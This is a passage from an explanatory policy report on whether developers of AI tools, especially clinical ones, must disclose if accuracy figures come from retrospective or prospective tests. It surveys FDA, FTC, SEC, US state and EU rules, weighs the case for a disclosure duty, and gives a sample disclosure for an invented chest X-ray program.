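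The FDA's main power is to keep a device from going on sale. If a device already on sale has false or misleading labelling, it is "misbranded", and the FDA can send the maker a warning letter or go to court to seize the product or stop its sale. A summary that truthfully reports 90% accuracy but leaves out the study design probably wouldn't make a device misbranded.

### Advertised accuracy and the Workado case

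Federal law usually does not require a company that sells an ordinary AI product in the US to publish an accuracy figure. If the company advertises one, it must already have evidence for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, and it has long treated a factual claim in an advertisement as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of evidence, the company must have at least that evidence. A company that advertised "90% accurate on new patients as they arrived" would therefore lack the required evidence if it had tested only archived cases. Advertising only "90% accurate" would give it more flexibility in the kind of evidence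 it could use.

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In an April 2025 complaint, the FTC cited independent testing that found the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had also claimed that the developers used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively.

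The difference between the figures could change whether someone should rely on the detector. Suppose an editor can tell AI writing from human writing 60% of the time, and her errors are independent of the detector's. If the detector is 98% accurate, it is right in 97% of their disagreements, so she should follow it. If it is 53% accurate, it is right in only 43% of them, so she should keep her own answer.

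The FTC's order, made final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The order also requires Workado to keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports. Workado paid no fine in the settlement, but each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate.

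The order doesn't require Workado to publish its test results or describe them in its advertisements. The company could comply by running a sound test and advertising the result as a single percentage, or by not mentioning accuracy at all. Enforcement also comes only after a claim has been made. By the time the FTC acted, people had already used the 98% figure to decide whether to buy the detector, and perhaps whether to believe its results.

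### Backtested returns

Investment firms have the same problem as developers who test on old records. An adviser can design a strategy in 2026, already knowing what the markets did from 2016 to 2025, then calculate what the strategy would have earned in those years and advertise the result.

Trying many strategies inflates the best result, just as trying many models does. Suppose an adviser backtests twenty independent strategies over ten years, and none is inherently better than the market. If each strategy's annual return relative to the market has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best of the twenty will, on average, beat the market in the backtest by about 6 points a year.

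The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with this in its Marketing Rule for investment advisers, which it adopted in December 2020. The rule defines "hypothetical performance" as results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved. It specifically includes backtests, in which an adviser applies a strategy to data from a period when it wasn't using the strategy. An adviser may put such results in an advertisement only if it:

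- has policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the financial situation and investment goals of the intended audience
- gives enough information for that audience to understand how it calculated the results and what it assumed
- gives enough information, or in some cases offers it, for the audience to understand the risks and limits of using the results to make investment decisions

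The relevance condition goes beyond disclosure by limiting who can be shown a backtest. The SEC explained that advisers generally couldn't meet it in advertisements for a mass audience, because they wouldn't know enough about the readers. So a backtest may be acceptable in a presentation to a pension fund that has analysts to question it, but usually not on a public website, even with a warning attached. None of the rules on AI systems described above limits the audience for a retrospective result in this way.

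In August 2023 the SEC brought its first case under the amended rule, against Titan Global Capital Management. Titan had advertised annualized returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. It hadn't explained that it calculated this hypothetical figure by assuming the strategy's performance in its first three weeks would continue for a whole year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to about 2,700% over a year. Titan paid more than $1 million to settle this and other charges. A month later, nine more firms paid a combined $850,000 for putting hypothetical performance on their websites without the required policies.

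The SEC's rule separates results that clients actually got from all others, which is not quite the same as separating prospective from retrospective validation. An adviser might fix a strategy on 1 January, record its trades each day without using anyone's money, and report the result in December. This is a prospective test, like a silent run of a hospital program, and hindsight can't have improved the result. The SEC still counts the returns as hypothetical because no actual portfolio earned them. A strict equivalent for the X-ray program would separate its record in patient care from every earlier test, including the silent run.

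### Laws on the most powerful models

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU, which cover the most capable general-purpose models, mainly concern safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about that risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law requires developers to state how often their models give right answers.

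The EU's rules for general-purpose models require developers to disclose limited information about performance. Developers must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. If the model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk, they must also keep detailed documentation of their evaluations and results, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see. The public has no right to see this documentation, and no provision requires developers to separate results on old questions from results on new ones.

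The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who must inform whom | What they must disclose about performance | Must they name the type of validation? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | provider to deployer | expected accuracy, its metrics, and circumstances that may affect it | no | national authorities; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
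| US HTI-1 source attributes (until 28 December 2026) | certified software developer to selected hospital users | validity on data from the training source and from elsewhere, with gaps marked | internal or external, yes; retrospective or prospective, no | loss of certification |
| FDA device rules | maker to users; public summary or information on request | clinical tests relied on; detailed test results for some types of device | not as a separate item | refusal of clearance; warning letters; court action |
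| FTC advertising law | no general duty to disclose | nothing, but any advertised figure needs evidence | no, but a claimed type of test must be true | orders; fines for breaking them |
| SEC Marketing Rule | investment adviser to the audience of its advertisement | assumptions, risks and limits of any hypothetical results | no fixed label, but backtests must meet extra conditions | inspections; fines |
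| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (the latter from January 2027) | large frontier developer to the public and the state | nothing on accuracy; safety frameworks and risk information | no | state penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | developer to companies that build on the model, and to the AI Office | capabilities and limitations; evaluation results for systemic-risk models, to the AI Office only | no | AI Office; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

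## The case for and against a duty to say how a system was validated

Under almost all of these laws, a developer can report an accuracy figure without stating whether it comes from old records or new cases. The argument for changing this has four premises:

1. Retrospective and prospective results differ in how well they predict a system's performance in use.
2. Users can't tell from an accuracy figure which kind of test produced it.
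3. If developers disclosed the type of test, users would make better decisions, or the people who buy, review and insure systems for them would.
4. The gain would be worth the cost.

If all four are true, developers should have to state the type of test they used. This is a narrow duty, because a developer that had tested its system only on archived cases could keep selling it as long as it disclosed this.

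### How much the type of test predicts

The argument is strongest when developers test their own systems, because they can report the best of many versions, unlike outsiders who test a finished program. Outside tests of Epic's deterioration program gave similar results whether they were retrospective or prospective.

A retrospective result therefore deserves a large discount if the developer produced it with its own data, but perhaps only a small one if an independent hospital produced it. If developers only had to disclose that a test was retrospective, both results would carry the same label. To distinguish them, the duty would also have to require developers to state who ran the test and when they locked the version of the system.

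Calling a test "prospective" can hide just as much, and firms might choose easy prospective tests to earn the label. For example, the program that is right on 98% of common cases and 58% of the rarest fifth would score 98% if its maker tested it only on new patients with common conditions, but hospitals would get 90% across all cases. Tests can also leave patients out for innocent reasons. The 2026 test of Epic's updated sepsis program excluded patients whom the program couldn't yet score.

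The remedy is to make developers state how many eligible cases they left out of the test. If a developer left out 400 of 2,000 patients and the system scored 98% on the rest, a buyer can work out that accuracy on all 2,000 was between 78% and 98%.

### Whether buyers could work it out

A buyer who knows the field can often guess how a tool was tested, so a duty to disclose this would mostly confirm what she already assumed. Suppose one tool in ten has had a prospective test, and half of the makers with such a test mention it. Then 95 of every 100 tools come with no mention of a prospective test, and only 5 of those 95 have had one. A buyer who takes silence to mean "no prospective test" will be right about 95% of the time.

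Few patients know that prospective tests exist, let alone that they are rare. The word "prospective" also has no agreed meaning. Researchers disagree about whether the 2021 study of Epic's sepsis program was prospective, so a brochure could easily call a test on stored records prospective. A legal definition would help even expert buyers, because they could then trust the word.

Buyers can also ask, but may not get an answer. In 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into racial bias in hospital algorithms. In a letter opposing the removal of the federal label for predictive tools, the California Department of Justice (2026) reports that many hospitals knew little about how vendors built their models, and relied on the vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. The letter doesn't give the number of hospitals, and the inquiry was about bias rather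 than accuracy. Still, a hospital that can't find out how a vendor built a model will probably struggle to find out how the vendor tested it.

### Whether anyone would act on it

The third premise has the least support. Patients in the smartwatch survey barely preferred an externally validated app to an internally validated one, and the Wisconsin court's warnings didn't change bail decisions. ASTP/ONC, the agency behind the federal label, had assumed that hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable when choosing tools. In 2025 it concluded that this assumption "was incorrect".

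The physicians in Hussain and colleagues' cancer experiment also seemed poorly prepared to use such information. On average, they rated their comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5, and one said that doctors don't really think about its specific problems because "people in medicine are not trained to do that".

The California Department of Justice disagrees with the agency. In its letter, the department says health care providers told its investigators they needed clear information from vendors. It also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition has tried its own model cards in 36 health systems. The department argues that if providers find such cards hard to use, this "warrants revisiting, rather than retreating from" the requirement.

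Neither side has good evidence. People who join a coalition for responsible AI are likely to favour transparency, and calling it important commits them to nothing. But the agency looked for public evidence of use less than a year after the label appeared, and a hospital that rejects a tool because of its label has little reason to announce it. Neither side cites a study comparing hospitals' purchases with and without the label, which could settle the matter.

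The premise is more plausible for people who choose systems on behalf of others. A purchasing committee can take an afternoon to study a label that a nurse would never open, and its decision affects every patient the tool is used on. Nonalgorithmic adds that the label gave hospitals a record of the vendor's promises to compare with the tool's later performance. An insurer could ask for the same information before setting a hospital's premium. The internists who read drug trial summaries showed that trained readers can respond to the rigour of evidence, but none of the experiments on AI described so far tested a purchasing committee or an insurer.

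Readers who notice the type of test may also give it too much weight. Suppose program A was right on 72% of new cases in a prospective test, and an outside hospital found program B right on 80% of archived cases. Even if B does 5 points worse on new cases, it will be right on 75% of them and is still the better choice. A buyer who assumes that a prospective test means a better program will pick A.

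Disclosing a weakness can also raise confidence in a model. After reading that the cancer model had not learned from similar patients, one physician told Hussain and colleagues, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it". Across the experiment, though, this information usually moved confidence in the right direction. Hussain and colleagues think specific facts about training data can help people trust a model appropriately in a way generic explanations don't.

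One suggestion is that designers consider making doctors review a model's quality before they see its predictions. This would stop doctors from committing to an answer too early, but it could also backfire. People identifying animals and judging crowds followed an AI more, whether it was right or wrong, when they had to watch videos about it. A safer step is to print the type of test, the result and the number of cases together, and to ban badges that show only the word "prospective".

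### What it would cost

A developer that knows how it tested its system can state the type of validation in one line. The federal label required 31 items and came with a duty to manage risks, so complaints about its burden don't show that a much shorter disclosure would be burdensome.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a short disclosure costs a developer $10,000 for each version, and a hospital that buys a poor tool wastes $100,000 on licences and staff time. The duty would pay for itself if it prevented one bad purchase for every ten disclosures. A cheap duty can therefore be worthwhile even if most people ignore the disclosures, but the money is wasted if no purchase changes as a result.

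Developers object to unequal treatment as well as cost. The EHR Association (2026), a trade group for makers of health record software, welcomed the final rule that removes the label, though its short statement didn't mention the label. In a 2025 letter quoted by ASTP/ONC, the association called it "simply unacceptable" that companies outside the certification program had no such duties. Extending the duty to those companies would also end the unequal treatment, but the agency acknowledges it lacks the authority to treat all similar products alike.

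The California Department of Justice replies that even a partial rule reaches most of the market, because nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software. The department also accuses the agency of settling for the "lowest common denominator". The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) similarly warned, before the rule was final, that the government was about to make oversight "weaker, not stronger".

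ONC, as the agency is now called, argues that its deregulation will lower barriers to entry, increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Lower barriers would matter most to small developers. A duty to state the type of test wouldn't force them to run a prospective one, but buyers who read the disclosures might insist on it. If a prospective test costs $300,000, that adds $3,000 per customer for a company with 100 hospitals and $60,000 for one with five.

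Hospitals could reduce this burden by running silent tests together and sharing the results. Small developers could also benefit, because a good result in a standard format would help them compete without a famous name.

The remaining objection is that models change faster than trials finish, as Hussain and colleagues expect. But a silent run is much quicker than a randomized trial when the outcome is common. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day collects 2,000 in 20 days, though doctors also need time to settle the diagnoses. The objection is much stronger for rare outcomes, such as the gut infections at Michigan.

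A developer that updates a model can run the new version on the cases used to test the old one. If the two versions give the same answer to a yes-or-no question on 98% of the cases, their accuracy on the full set can differ by at most 2 percentage points. This is a retrospective test of the new version, and the developer should label it as one. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to make vendors supply the label's items again with every model update.

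### Other ways to protect users

A label helps only if somebody reads it. Hussain and colleagues think having regulators screen models before sale is more sustainable than expecting every clinician to appraise them. They would combine screening with better interfaces and more teaching about AI in medical schools.

Screening protects people who never read anything about the system. But approval doesn't help a hospital choose between two approved programs, and people often overestimate what it means. If the regulator required a prospective test, small developers would also have to pay more than under a disclosure duty, since they couldn't sell anything until they had paid for the test.

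Permission to use a system can expand in stages as evidence accumulates. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three stages for a clinical system. It would start by watching for problems and alerting staff. Once it proved reliable, it could make recommendations that people review. It could take limited actions itself, under continued supervision, only after convincing evidence of safety. Better evidence would therefore change what the system does even if its users never read that evidence. This is a proposal, with no experiment to show that it works, and staff of a health company helped write it.

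Registering tests in advance solves a different problem, selective publication. A developer could run five small prospective tests of the same program and publish only the luckiest result. If it had to register each test before starting, along with the version, the planned cases and the measure of success, buyers would know about the other four. Registration works less well for retrospective tests, because a developer can look at the archive before it registers anything.

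Continuous reporting would show how a system performs in actual use. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

This isn't the AI's error rate, because it may have been designed to leave doubtful requests to people, and the figures don't show whether the 62% it approved were right. The public learned of the figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals keep similar records of the alerts their staff override and the outputs they reverse. Such records can reveal a decline that no earlier test could have found, but only after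 patients have been exposed to it. Collecting enough of them also takes time, since even 200 checked cases leave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for a program that is 90% accurate.

An interface that flags doubtful cases can help people decide when to follow the system, which a general disclosure can't do. Hussain and colleagues suggest warnings when a patient is unlike those in the training data. But Zabolotnii and colleagues point out that too many flags can swamp the people who check them, so they would save extra checks for findings where a mistake could do the most harm. The income experiment showed that misleading signals are also dangerous. A developer would therefore need to validate the flags too, and buyers would want to know whether it had done so on old cases or new ones.

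### A six-line disclosure

A disclosure for an invented program, Chest Reader, could look like this:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Version | Chest Reader 4.2 |
| Date locked | 1 March 2026 |
| Cases and sites | 2,000 of the 2,060 adult chest X-rays taken from March to May 2026 at two hospitals that supplied no training data; the other 60 were unreadable |
| Type of test | Prospective: the program gave its answers before doctors settled the diagnoses, and the doctors couldn't see them |
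| Tested by | The two hospitals' radiology departments, with funding from the maker |
| Result | Right on 1,720 of 2,000 (86%, 95% range 84.5% to 87.5%); found 240 of 300 cases of pneumonia; wrongly flagged 220 of 1,700 patients without it |

A hospital buyer can first check whether version 4.2 is the one for sale. If the maker now sells 4.5, she can ask how often the two versions give the same answer on these 2,000 X-rays.

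She can then apply the result to her own patients. In the test, 15% of patients had pneumonia, and so did 240 (52%) of the 460 patients the program flagged. Suppose only 5% of her patients have pneumonia and the program detects it equally well. For every 1,000 X-rays, it will flag 40 patients with pneumonia and about 123 without it, so only about 25% of its flags will be right. Its overall accuracy will still be about 87%, so she needs the full result, not just the overall accuracy.

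The 95% range accounts only for chance in the sample, and her hospital may differ from the two in the test. She could ask for a silent run on 300 of her own X-rays before she pays. A program that is really 86% accurate would almost never score below 80% on that many cases, so the contract could let her cancel if the program scores lower than that. If a rival maker advertises 92% from its own test on archived X-rays, she can't conclude that the rival's program is worse, but she can ask the rival for the same silent run.

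A patient can do much less, because she rarely chooses the program. If the program flags her X-ray, she could see that nearly half of the flagged patients in the test didn't have pneumonia, and ask what else supports the diagnosis before she starts treatment. If the program doesn't flag it, she could see that 60 of the 1,540 unflagged patients, or 4%, did have pneumonia, and know to go back if she gets worse. A parent could notice that the test included only adults and ask whether a radiologist will also read their child's X-ray.

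Few patients would work out the 52% or the 4% themselves, so a version for patients should state both figures. The federal label offers a partial model. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to give users a plain-language description, on the screen or through a link. Even in plain language, the line about the type of test would give a patient little to act on, and it would benefit her mainly if the hospital's buyer had read it first.
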